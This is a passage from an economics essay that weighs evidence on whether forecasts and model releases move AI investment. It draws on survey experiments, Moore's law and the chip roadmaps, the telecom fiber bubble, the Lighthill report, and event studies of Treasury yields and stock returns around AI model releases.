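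People can change their beliefs without changing the decision one would expect. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) told German tax advisors how far software could automate the jobs in their firms, which the advisors had underestimated. The advisors then saw a higher risk of automation but kept their short-run hiring plans the same. Their plans to train staff and adopt the technology increased, as did their expectations of productivity and profit.

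### The evidence from inflation

The best evidence that expectations change real business decisions comes from outside AI. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele (2020), in *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions*, used a Bank of Italy survey that repeatedly told a random subset of firms the latest inflation rate and left the others uninformed, so the two groups had different expectations of future inflation while facing the same economy. Higher expected inflation led firms to raise prices, seek more credit, and cut jobs and capital. While the central bank could not lower its interest rate further, firms raised prices more and did not cut jobs.

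Giving firms one publicly available number changed their hiring and investment. The same probably holds for AI, where managers are also badly informed about facts that are easy to find. The direction of the effect is harder to generalize. In textbook theory, higher expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms and should encourage investment, but Italian firms invested less, and the effect on employment depended on monetary policy at the time. The managers in Merritt and colleagues' study planned to buy less AI in response to a story about powerful AI, which would also have been hard to predict from the forecast alone.

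Inflation figures also differ from AGI forecasts. A statistical office publishes inflation every month by a settled method, and nearly every firm can use it when setting prices. Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and they disagree about what would count as reaching it. The decisions differ too, because an Italian manufacturer can reverse a price rise the next quarter, but a company can't undo a half-built data center that easily.

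People also weigh a forecast by its source. *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) reports four experiments with 3,600 American participants, who moved their expectations of investment returns toward an analyst's forecast. They moved less when the analyst had used AI, because they found the forecast less credible. Readers who doubt the forecaster may discount an AI timeline in the same way, as Menon and Zhang suspect their participants did with the 2026 timeline.

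### From answers to spending

Most of these experiments end by asking people what they intend to do. Battiston and colleagues also checked whether people followed through. When they offered participants three real petitions on Change.org, almost 43 percent said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did. In the control group, more than a quarter of those willing to sign chose the optimistic petition, but it received only 12 percent of the actual signatures. These results can't be applied directly to corporate budgets, since a manager who reports a plan to a central bank may already have the money approved. But a shift in companies' stated plans could still be much larger than the resulting change in spending, and the gap might be wider for some kinds of plans than for others.

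The effects of survey experiments can last for months or longer, at least where researchers have checked. Menkhoff still found differences after a year. *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (2026) followed private investors at an online bank after half of them learned that past stock returns barely predict future ones. The information changed their beliefs persistently. Among investors who had expected markets to bounce back after a fall, those who received the information bought significantly less stock during the Covid-19 crash months later, according to their account records. Menon and Zhang, and Merritt and colleagues, questioned people in a single session, so nobody knows how long the effects they found lasted.

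The people who matter most for the buildout also differ from the participants. Merritt and colleagues' productivity video increased support for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams used AI less than daily, but not among those whose teams used it every day. Executives at AI companies know far more about AI than either group, so a published forecast would probably teach them little. They might still respond to what they learn from a forecast about their competitors' beliefs, as the European firms responded to news of their rivals.

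The experiment tested the effect of one video, so its null result doesn't mean that years of forecasts had no effect. By late 2025, most managers in the control group had presumably heard many claims that AI would transform productivity, and over 70 percent of the sample already viewed AI favorably. If earlier forecasts had persuaded nearly everyone, one more would have no effect, and the researchers would see the same null result as if forecasts had never mattered.

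An experiment that gives a forecast to scattered firms also misses the effects of giving it to every firm. A firm that responds alone can buy the chips it wants at the going price. When every firm reads the same forecast, each may invest more because it expects the others to, or they may bid up the price of scarce chips and get few extra ones.

None of these experiments gave forecasts of AI progress to the people who finance data centers or write AI policy. The most informative such experiment would recruit investment funds and lenders. Each quarter, all of them would receive the same summary of model releases and test results. A random half would also receive a published forecast with an early date for a milestone such as the automation of programming, and the other half would receive an equally reputable forecast with a late date. After two years, the researchers would compare how much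 money each group had put into AI. Since both groups would have had the same news, the difference would measure the effect of the forecast date. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 funds in each group, which would be difficult but not unrealistic to recruit.

Researchers could randomly invite legislators' staff or fund managers to a private briefing on *AI 2027* with its authors, since the forecast itself is too famous to withhold from a control group. Suppose, hypothetically, that invitations raise attendance from 10 to 50 percent and that invited funds invest 2 percent more on average than uninvited ones. If invitations affect investment only through attendance, the briefing raised investment by an average of 5 percent (2 divided by 0.4) among funds whose managers attended because they were invited. For legislative staff, researchers could measure the bills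 their offices draft or the hearings they request.

Such experiments still could not test how forecasts affect the largest purchases, because only a handful of companies make them, too few to divide at random into comparable groups.

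## Earlier technology forecasts and the investment that followed

Some earlier technology forecasts reached the companies and governments that make the largest purchases, and the outcomes are known. Examples include Moore's law in the chip industry, the late-1990s claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, and the predictions about AI that governments acted on in the 1970s and 1980s. The important questions in each case are who used the forecast, what they changed, and what they would probably have done without it.

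### Moore's law before the roadmaps

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a chemist at Fairchild Semiconductor who later co-founded Intel, drew a line through five data points about the cost of making chips. Mollick (2006) explains in *Establishing Moore's Law* that each point showed the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest to produce. Adding components spread the cost of the silicon over more of them, but beyond some number, defects ruined too many chips. The lowest-cost number of components had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

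That forecast was quite accurate, and in 1975 Moore changed it to a doubling about every two years. Moore knew a new kind of memory chip was in development and expected it to leave little room for further design improvements by about 1980. The new chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and growth slowed almost at once. The two-year rate was right, but chips held fewer components than Moore had predicted.

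The popular press later settled on 18 months, but nobody Mollick spoke to could trace the origin of that figure. Mollick's own fit to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s gave 26 months. Over ten years, doubling every 12 months multiplies the number of components by about 1,000, while doubling every 26 months multiplies it by about 25. The law has a reputation for accuracy partly because people changed what it meant.

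The Computer History Museum's *1965* repeats the common view that Moore's forecast became a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore's own account suggests that this took time. He told Mollick, about the 1975 version, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." If he is right, the trend held for at least a decade with little influence from the forecast.

Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore played a more active part, designing the law as a tool to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. The two accounts may describe different periods, and Moore may also have been too modest when he recalled the event thirty years later.

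Mollick's best evidence concerns competition. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government paid about $250 million toward a joint research program by five electronics companies. Japanese firms then brought the next generation of memory chips, the 64K, to market almost two years before most American firms, which had fallen behind because they tried to include features meant for the following generation. The first sellers could expand production and cut their costs, while latecomers had to match falling prices even though their own costs were higher. Mollick argues that before the Japanese entered the market, the American delays would only have postponed the whole generation.

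Firms suffered under this pressure if they were slow or tried to jump ahead, so the industry kept a steady pace. It would have done so even if no manager had heard of Moore's law. In a 1990s passage that Mollick quotes, MacKenzie complained that hardly anyone had studied what determined the pattern, because economists and sociologists treated it as natural.

### The semiconductor roadmaps

The case that the forecast influenced investment is much stronger after about 1990, when the industry turned it into a schedule. Chipmakers advance in steps called technology nodes, each of which shrinks the smallest feature on a chip by about 30 percent and so halves the area a component needs. Each node requires new lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns), materials and design software, and different companies make them. These suppliers need to coordinate their timing, because one that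 finishes two years early has no customers and one that finishes late can delay everyone else.

Intel could therefore follow Moore's law only if its suppliers did too. According to Lécuyer, this is why Moore and his close associates promoted the law so heavily and created the national and international roadmaps, which set the direction and pace of innovation across the industry.

Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, found that new chip manufacturing nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and about every two years after that. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, an American research consortium, had sponsored a roadmap explicitly intended to speed up new manufacturing technology and so help American chipmakers compete. Flamm concludes that the coordination "apparently succeeded" in raising the pace for over a decade. With processing costs per area of silicon roughly constant,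 the faster pace would make the cost of a transistor, the basic switch on a chip, fall by almost 30 percent a year instead of 21 percent.

Flamm also describes a rival cause. Intel stopped making memory chips in 1985 and fell behind in manufacturing. In 1991 it adopted a node three years after the memory makers. To catch up, it began moving to a new node every two years while the rest of the industry took three, and it succeeded in 1997. Intel might have done this without a roadmap, since a company that is behind can buy equipment that already exists. But once it had caught up, it needed suppliers to develop new equipment every two years, and the roadmap probably helped with that.

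Over twelve years, a two-year cycle multiplies the number of components in a given area by 64, and a three-year cycle by 16. Even if the roadmap caused the entire change from a three-year to a two-year cycle, it would account for only a fourfold gain on top of the sixteenfold gain the industry was already on course to make.

Demand was one cause of the sixteenfold gain. Semiconductor manufacturing grew from 0.04 percent of US GDP in 1958 to 0.77 percent in 1997, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), and buyers took almost every memory chip the industry could make. Flamm also credits cheaper computers, which reduced the cost of designing and manufacturing the next chips. This feedback loop works through engineering costs and does not depend on anyone believing a forecast.

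The chip-industry executive Wally Rhines, quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, goes further. He argues that a learning curve, in which costs fall predictably as an industry gains experience, would have cut the cost of a transistor in any case. Solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing show similar declines. On this view, Soviet engineers cut off from the West would also have reduced costs exponentially, though perhaps at a different pace. The roadmap could still have affected the pace of the decline, because a learning curve relates cost to the number of chips already made and does not determine how quickly companies make them. A schedule that brought production forward could make costs fall sooner along the same curve.

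The slowdown shows that a shared expectation was not enough to keep chip development on schedule. In 2005 Intel's head of manufacturing technology expected the industry to move to larger silicon wafers, 450 millimeters across, at the 22-nanometer node. Earlier moves to larger wafers had repeatedly brought processing costs back down. Intel adopted the node in 2012 without the 450-millimeter wafers, which had still not appeared in 2017. Intel had built its marketing around the two-year cycle since 2007, but the cycle ended in 2014, and by 2018 Intel was taking about four years to reach its next node.

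It is hard to tell from these dates whether physical limits or the loss of coordination slowed the industry. Flamm dates the last official roadmap to 2012 and says that Intel and others reportedly withdrew around then, so coordination broke down before the pace slowed. But the companies may have left because they saw that the pace was becoming too expensive. The roadmap probably sped the industry up within limits set by physics and cost, and stopped doing so when the industry reached them. In MacKenzie's terms, it was Barnesian for about two decades, because using the forecast helped the industry meet it.

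### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In April 1998, a US Department of Commerce white paper reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which amounts to more than twelvefold growth a year. It cited an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest companies carrying traffic between networks. Odlyzko's *off-topic* (2010), a post to a network operators' mailing list, traces the figure through a paper by the software company Inktomi to UUNET's Mike O'Dell.

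The true rate was far lower. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, estimated that traffic on the main American networks had about doubled each year since early 1997. He explains in *Internet growth* that traffic did double every three or four months for a short period in 1995 and 1996, and that people kept repeating the figure after growth had slowed.

Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. The main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months for six years would have multiplied that almost 17 million times. Odlyzko calculated that each of 500 million users would then have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

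The claim survived partly because outsiders could no longer see the traffic data. Until the end of 1994, the US National Science Foundation funded the main network, and its traffic statistics were public. Commercial carriers then took over, and most of them kept their figures private, so Odlyzko had to rely on scattered and often circumstantial evidence. Yu (2010), replying in the same thread, recalled that the 100-day figure described only UUNET's own traffic over a limited period. If so, the Commerce Department's paper wrongly applied one company's short-term growth rate to the whole internet.

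James Crowe, head of the fiber company Level 3, told financial analysts in late 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and cited this as proof that the supply of fiber could not meet demand. On its own, this shows only that Crowe cited the claim, which made Level 3's prospects look better. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko blame the surge in telecom investment on both the high growth that really occurred and the belief that growth was even higher. They don't estimate how much each contributed.

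By Odlyzko's figures, the length of long-distance fiber in the United States grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same years, equipment that sends many colors of light down one strand increased the capacity of each fiber about a hundredfold. Total potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

Demand grew so little because the internet was still a small part of the network. At the end of 1997 it used about 10 percent of long-distance bandwidth, while voice calls and private business lines used about 45 percent each. Voice was growing by 10 percent a year, private lines by 40 percent and the internet by 100 percent. At those rates, 100 units of traffic would grow to about 400 in four years, with the internet accounting for 160. Carriers that planned for explosive growth overestimated the internet's growth rate and then applied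 it to all other traffic.

New equipment on the existing fiber could in principle have handled this growth many times over. But carriers that knew the true rate would still have laid some new fiber, because new entrants had no old fiber to upgrade. A stock market boom also made it cheap to raise money, and internet traffic that doubled each year was already extraordinary growth to plan for. Carriers did not fully act on the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, since nobody built for the increase of about 25,000 times that this rate would have produced in four years.

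The undersea cable company Global Crossing offers some evidence on the investment decisions themselves. Odlyzko, whom lawyers consulted in litigation after the crash, learned that its business plan correctly assumed demand would double each year. The plan also assumed that competitors would struggle to obtain the special fiber, ships and permits. Many entered the market anyway, according to Odlyzko because they believed the myth of faster growth, and the competition ruined Global Crossing. If he is right, a company with an accurate forecast can lose money because its rivals believe an inflated one. His account of the rivals' motives is an inference, and their internal plans would be better evidence.

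Hogendorn (2006), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, questions how much of the building was excessive. Carriers often swapped or leased capacity on each other's routes, so several could count the same miles. Counting only the miles each carrier owned, Hogendorn found much more moderate entry and no sign of the strategic behavior that leads to excessive entry. Accounts of dozens of redundant networks are therefore exaggerated. These findings are compatible with Odlyzko's figures because Hogendorn counted the length of routes and Odlyzko the length of fiber, and a carrier can lay many strands along one route.

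Skeptics also spoke up well before the crash. In a February 1999 trade magazine article, *are you heading for BANDWIDTH BLOAT?*, Richards (1999) asked whether a glut was coming.

The building could have made the forecast true if new capacity created its own traffic, as the slogan "build it and they will come" implied. Odlyzko tested this idea with data from the Swiss academic network. Traffic on its link from the United States grew by 88 percent a year from May 1996 to February 2001, while capacity grew by 165 percent a year. When the network tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in December 1998, traffic grew slightly faster, but only briefly. Two further increases in 2000, which took capacity from 64 to 310 million bits per second, brought no unusual growth. One academic link can't represent all users, but extra capacity did little to speed up traffic growth there, even though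 users had been short of it.

The claim thus met Merton's first condition for a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it was false and changed what people did. It failed the second because users created the traffic, so carriers could not make the claim true by building capacity. The boom collapsed when investors realized how far capacity exceeded demand. Suppliers of equipment and fiber suffered the worst losses, while total revenue from telecom services kept rising.

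### Governments, Japan and the Lighthill report

Governments have also raised and cut AI budgets after hearing predictions about the field. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey Programme for advanced computing. That year the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which put about $1 billion into computing research over the following decade. The Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing the machines its planners had described.

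As with the traffic claim, a failed prediction seems to have led governments to spend a good deal of public money. But the ministry had also run the chip program of 1976 to 1979, and by 1983 Japanese firms held three-quarters of the world market for the main type of memory chip. An American official who feared the Fifth Generation may have been reacting mainly to sales that American firms had already lost, and might have supported a research program without the prediction. The Japanese announcement was also a funded plan, so rival governments were responding to a competitor's planned spending as well as to a prediction about computers, much as European firms planned to invest more in AI after learning how many of their rivals had done so.

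A decade earlier, British AI research had suffered from a pessimistic assessment. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. McCarthy, one of AI's founders, says in his hostile response, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, that the review was meant to help the council decide on funding requests. According to an overview published with the report, Lighthill (1973), the council already faced a pressing request from researchers at Edinburgh, who wanted it to buy a DEC-10, the American computer that most of their American colleagues used.

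Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, was most critical of work meant to connect automation with the study of the brain, including work on robots. He also wrote that work on proving mathematical theorems had fallen short of hopes because of the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast with the size of a problem that a faster computer barely helps. He praised one program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which could hold a conversation about toy blocks, but cautioned against generalizing from a single success.

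Support for AI in Britain then fell sharply, and many histories treat the report as a major cause. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, went through Lighthill's papers and found that the council had given the apparently independent review "a preliminary steer." Because the council's own leaning had influenced the report, it is harder to attribute the whole change to the report. Edinburgh's AI group had also attracted hostility from other departments, which resented its publicity and light teaching duties. The council published comments alongside the report from the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, who basically agreed with its conclusions, so a different reviewer might have given similar advice.

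Some evidence points the other way. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill wrote that the changes of direction and organization "that followed my Report" had helped the field. He had an obvious reason to think so, and the report need not have caused the changes that followed it. Most likely, the report made cuts easier to defend, and perhaps deeper, when the council was already inclined to make them. The best test would be the council's spending plans from before September 1971, when its head first wrote to Lighthill about the review. If those plans already showed AI budgets falling, the report mostly justified cuts the council had already planned.

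The council's advisers did not follow the verdict for long. In October 1982, when Britain was already preparing its response to Japan, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

### What made influence strong

The roadmaps had the most influence because chipmakers and their suppliers needed to be ready at the same time. A supplier could not work out from physics and demand alone when its customers would want a new machine. The roadmaps gave suppliers a date, which became more reliable as more companies planned around it. Fiber companies had no such need to coordinate. They competed for the same customers, so each new network made the others less valuable, and a forecast that led them all to invest at once helped to ruin them.

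Anyone with a microscope could count the components on a chip, and Moore revised his forecast when growth was about to change. Only the carriers had the traffic figures, so an error based on two unusual years lasted until the crash. The lack of independent data helped the wrong forecast attract investment, but did not help it come true.

A forecast's chance of coming true depended on who controlled the outcome. The companies that believed the semiconductor roadmap also built the chips, but those that believed the traffic claim could not make people use the internet more. AI forecasts include both kinds. A developer that believes a forecast of more capable models can buy chips and train such models, though they may still disappoint. It can also build data centers because it believes a revenue forecast, but the revenue depends on customers.

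## How markets react to new AI models

When a company releases an AI model, investors can try it and trade the same day, and unlike board decisions, their trades leave a public record. Because the release is news about AI capabilities, a price change around it mainly measures d in the earlier regression, the direct effect of news, rather than g, the influence of a forecast. The size of d matters because anyone who claims that a forecast moved investment has to allow for the direct effect of news first.

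Market prices are also only indirectly linked to investment. Someone who buys Nvidia shares on the stock exchange pays another shareholder, not Nvidia. A company benefits from a higher share price when it sells new shares, and from a lower interest rate when it borrows.

### How an event study works

The standard guide to the method is MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*. The researcher first chooses an event window, the days on which the news could have affected the price. An earlier period, the estimation window, shows how the stock normally behaves. *Session 01 Foundations*, a set of lecture notes, gives its usual length as 120 to 250 trading days. Over that period the researcher fits a straight line relating the stock's daily return, R, to the whole market's return, Rm. The slope, beta, measures how strongly the stock follows the market, and the intercept, alpha,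 is its average return on a day when the market is flat. The line gives an expected return for each day of the event window, and the abnormal return is whatever remains:

AR = R − (alpha + beta × Rm)

Adding up the daily abnormal returns gives the cumulative abnormal return. Suppose a chip company has an alpha of 0.05 percent and a beta of 1.5, and an AI lab releases a model on day 0:

| Day | Market return | Stock return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
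|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0% | −4.0% | −1.45% | −2.55% |
| 1 | +0.4% | +1.5% | +0.65% | +0.85% |
| 2 | −0.2% | −1.0% | −0.25% | −0.75% |

The stock's returns sum to −3.5 percent, but its cumulative abnormal return is −2.45 percent because the market also fell.

The researcher can test whether a 2.45 percent fall is unusual by repeating the calculation on placebo dates, which are randomly chosen days without a model release. If 350 of 1,000 placebo dates produce a cumulative abnormal return at least as far from zero, the p-value is 0.35, and the fall could easily be chance. A stock whose daily abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points would give roughly this result. Averaging across many releases helps because unrelated news tends to cancel out. With 30 separate releases, the chance variation in the average shrinks by a factor of about 5.5, and an average fall of 2.45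 percent would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

The formula also removes any reaction that the stock shares with the rest of the market. If a new model lowers all share prices by 1 percent, the method doesn't count that drop as a reaction to the model. This is a problem for studying AI because the largest AI companies make up a big part of the market index. *Event Studies*, a chapter in an online guide to data analysis, adds that an abnormal return only describes how a price moved relative to a benchmark, and that calling it an effect of the event requires further assumptions.

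### Government bonds around 30 releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the most thorough study of model releases, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at government bonds. They reasoned that Nvidia's shares could rise just because investors expect Nvidia to make more money. The payments on a US Treasury bond don't depend on which companies win in AI, so its price better reflects what investors expect for the whole economy.

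In the simplest theory, people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract their savings. News that makes either outcome more likely should therefore raise real long-term interest rates.

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. For each date, Andrews and Farboodi tracked the yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and on TIPS, which are Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation. A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it today and holding it until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises.

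They used windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of each release. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fell in 2025, so many windows overlapped. They used a regression to estimate the typical change in yields for each day before and after a release, then added up the daily changes, instead of fitting a line to a market index. Where two windows overlap, the regression assumes that the combined effect is the sum of the two releases' effects.

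Bond yields fell around the release of new AI models, by a simple average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that news leaked, since some outsiders had early access. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But yields would also start falling two or three weeks early if something unrelated to AI were pushing them down.

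They tested the result in two main ways. In the permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of placebo dates, with the same number of releases in each year, and counted how often the placebo dates produced a change as extreme as the real one. This assumes that releases fall at random within a year, which would be wrong if one lab rushed out a model in response to another lab's. In the time-shift test, they therefore kept the real dates and slid the whole history of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. This preserves the spacing of the releases but requires data from well after the last one, so they dropped every release after July 7, 2025, leaving 22 dates.

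With so many maturities tested, one might look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.039 for the 15-day window and 0.132 for the 30-day window. The time-shift test gave 0.080 and 0.150. A cautious reader would also allow for the choice between two windows by doubling each test's smaller p-value, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The evidence for all releases taken together is therefore suggestive rather than strong.

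Share prices showed even less of a reaction. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and Nvidia's stock mostly moved as they did around placebo dates. If releases regularly drew money into AI, Nvidia's shares would be an obvious place to see it, unless investors had expected most of the releases.

### Yields and forecasts moving together

Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so an average across all releases may hide opposite reactions. To separate the two groups, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website that combines people's probabilities for future events. More than 1,900 people had forecast when a single AI system would pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13.

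The fall in yields came almost entirely from the 17 releases around which the Metaculus date moved earlier. For those releases, the corrected p-values for the 15-day and 30-day windows were 0.007 and 0.040 in the permutation test, and 0.030 and 0.120 in the time-shift test. For the 13 releases around which the date moved later, no corrected p-value was below 0.7. In the 15-day window, the ten-year TIPS yield also tended to fall more when the date moved earlier by more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between the two changes. In the 30-day window, this relationship was weak and not significant.

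Capability news is a confounder here too, so this pattern doesn't show that forecasts move markets. A trader who has never heard of Metaculus could produce the same pattern by reacting to the new model. The timing doesn't suggest that forecasts lead markets either. Metaculus users aren't betting money, so Andrews and Farboodi expect them to react more slowly than traders. The paper also measures each revision from 15 trading days before the release to 15 days after it, so the split can't show whether the forecast or the yield changed first.

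The windows are long enough to contain other AI news. Those around Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini, released on January 30 and 31, 2025, include the day a Chinese rival's model set off a record fall in Nvidia's shares. Scenarios published without a new model are a better test of a forecast's influence.

The link between yields and the 17 releases held up fairly well in further tests. One worry was the failure of Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Dropping any single release date made little difference, but dropping certain pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant. The declines in yields persisted when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. They also remained significant for long-term bonds when the placebo dates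 came from the calendars of central bank meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions, rather than from all trading days.

Yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases, although they should rise on bad news about AI if they fall on good news. Andrews and Farboodi think these releases may not have been bad news overall. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. Nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast has stayed above 95 percent since then, with little room to rise.

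### Why yields might fall on good news

Yields fell on good news about AI, although the simple theory predicted that they would rise. Taken at face value, this means that investors came to expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that, to explain the fall, the average release would have had to lower either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Across 30 releases, the declines would total about 1.5 points of annual growth or almost 3 points of annual probability, which they consider surprisingly large.

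The 2025 version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024 according to Andrews and Farboodi's abstract, emphasized this explanation. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, accordingly answered the question in its title with "No". The 2026 version draws nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same pattern. It argues that investors must take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because otherwise the price of an asset unrelated to AI would not respond to a new model.

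Yields could also fall for other reasons while expected growth rises. AI may enrich shareholders but threaten the wages of people who mostly hold safe bonds, leading those people to save more. Or the gains may go to wealthy households, which save much of any extra income and put some of it into bonds.

A third possibility is that faster growth makes the US government a safer borrower. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that tax revenue grows with the economy, while much public spending does not. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and, if investors took full account of it, lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. The ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over 15 days around the 17 releases in the earlier version of the bond study.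 By their estimate, about a hundredth of a point of extra growth per release would explain that fall, which is much easier to believe than a collapse in expected growth. But if investors thought the government had become safer, insurance against its default should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of that insurance.

Interest rates may also be a poor guide to beliefs about AI. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a forum post, argues that nobody can get rich by betting that AGI will arrive early, because the bet ties up an investor's money until the investor is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. Someone who expects AGI soon would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending is too small to move interest rates. This is a good reason to doubt that yields show when investors expect AGI, though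 it doesn't explain why yields would fall when a lab releases a model.

The direction of the change in yields matters more than its cause for judging whether AI news draws in investment. If releases set off enough new borrowing for data centers to affect the whole bond market, yields should have risen. Their fall suggests that any upward pressure from such borrowing was too small to outweigh whatever was pushing yields down. Lower yields could still help the buildout a little by making loans cheaper. Yields on financially strong companies' bonds also fell around the 17 releases, and a company that borrowed $10 billion at 0.1 percentage points less would save $10 million a year.

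### Open and closed models

The result depends heavily on which model releases are included. Almost all the models in the bond study were closed, meaning the company does not release the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Its sample had 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and August 2025.

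Fifteen trading days after a closed release, the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below its trend, compared with 0.11 to 0.15 points above it after an open release. The difference was highly significant, although the rise after open releases was less certain on its own. With all 47 releases pooled, the effect was close to zero.

Björkegren points out that, if the 2025 estimates were right, the model releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, at a time when those yields averaged about 4.25 percent. It is hard to believe that a few releases had so large an effect while hardly anyone in the bond market noticed. If open releases push yields back up, the cumulative effect could be small, which eases this problem with the earlier result.

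Open and closed models use similar technology, so bond traders who were reacting to progress in AI should have reacted to both in the same direction, but they did not. They may instead care about who profits from AI. Closed models concentrate the gains in a few companies with plenty of cash, while open models let many ordinary firms build their own systems, which they might need to borrow to do. Björkegren also acknowledges that release dates may have coincided with other market movements, in which case AI did not cause the changes.

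The two studies also disagree about forecasts. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how yields moved between releases when the Metaculus date moved earlier and releases when it moved later. Combining open and closed models could hide a difference if their releases move yields in opposite directions. When Björkegren examined them separately, yields seemed to fall more after closed releases when the date moved earlier, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results barely change when they add Meta and DeepSeek, so the disagreement probably comes from the remaining open models, the method or the different end dates. A relationship that depends on such choices is weak evidence even that yields and forecasts respond to the same news.

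### Which shares gain from a new model

Stock indexes may hide a reaction because AI helps some companies and hurts others. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) compared individual companies. It used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, covering 380 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The researchers combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into an index of growth in AI use. They then measured how closely each company's share price had followed that index over the previous 13 weeks, and compared the fifth of companies that followed it most closely with the fifth that followed it least closely.

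Across 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stocks of the most exposed companies outperformed those of the least exposed by 1.7 percentage points between the release and the fifth trading day after it. Across 36 releases by other developers, the gap was 1.0 points. Some of each gap had nothing to do with AI, because stocks of the same kind, such as small companies or recent winners, tend to move together. Borri and colleagues estimated these patterns from 250 to 30 trading days before each release and subtracted them, using the abnormal return formula with six factors instead of one. The remaining gap was 0.9 points for the leading developers, significant only at the 10 percent level, and an insignificant 0.25 points for the others.

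The gap between 0.9 and 0.25 could well be chance, so it is weak evidence that investors respond to the best models and ignore the rest. It is only about 1.1 times its standard error, if the two groups of releases are independent. As with bonds, prices began to move before the releases. Counting from five days before, the most exposed companies gained about 3.5 percentage points more than the least exposed, before any adjustment.

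Many companies with high exposure on this measure do not build AI. AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, ranked highest in the S&P 500, while the chipmaker AMD had one of the most negative exposures. High-technology companies as a group had exposure close to zero. A rise in exposed shares after a release therefore does not necessarily mean that money is flowing to data centers or chips.

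Releases also explain only part of the exposed companies' gains. From March 2024 to March 2026, the most exposed fifth of companies beat the least exposed by 0.60 percent a week. In weeks without a release by a leading developer, the gap was still 0.34 percent. Investors may have been learning about AI from company results, customers and their own use of the models, and possibly from forecasts, but the data can't distinguish between these sources.

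### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

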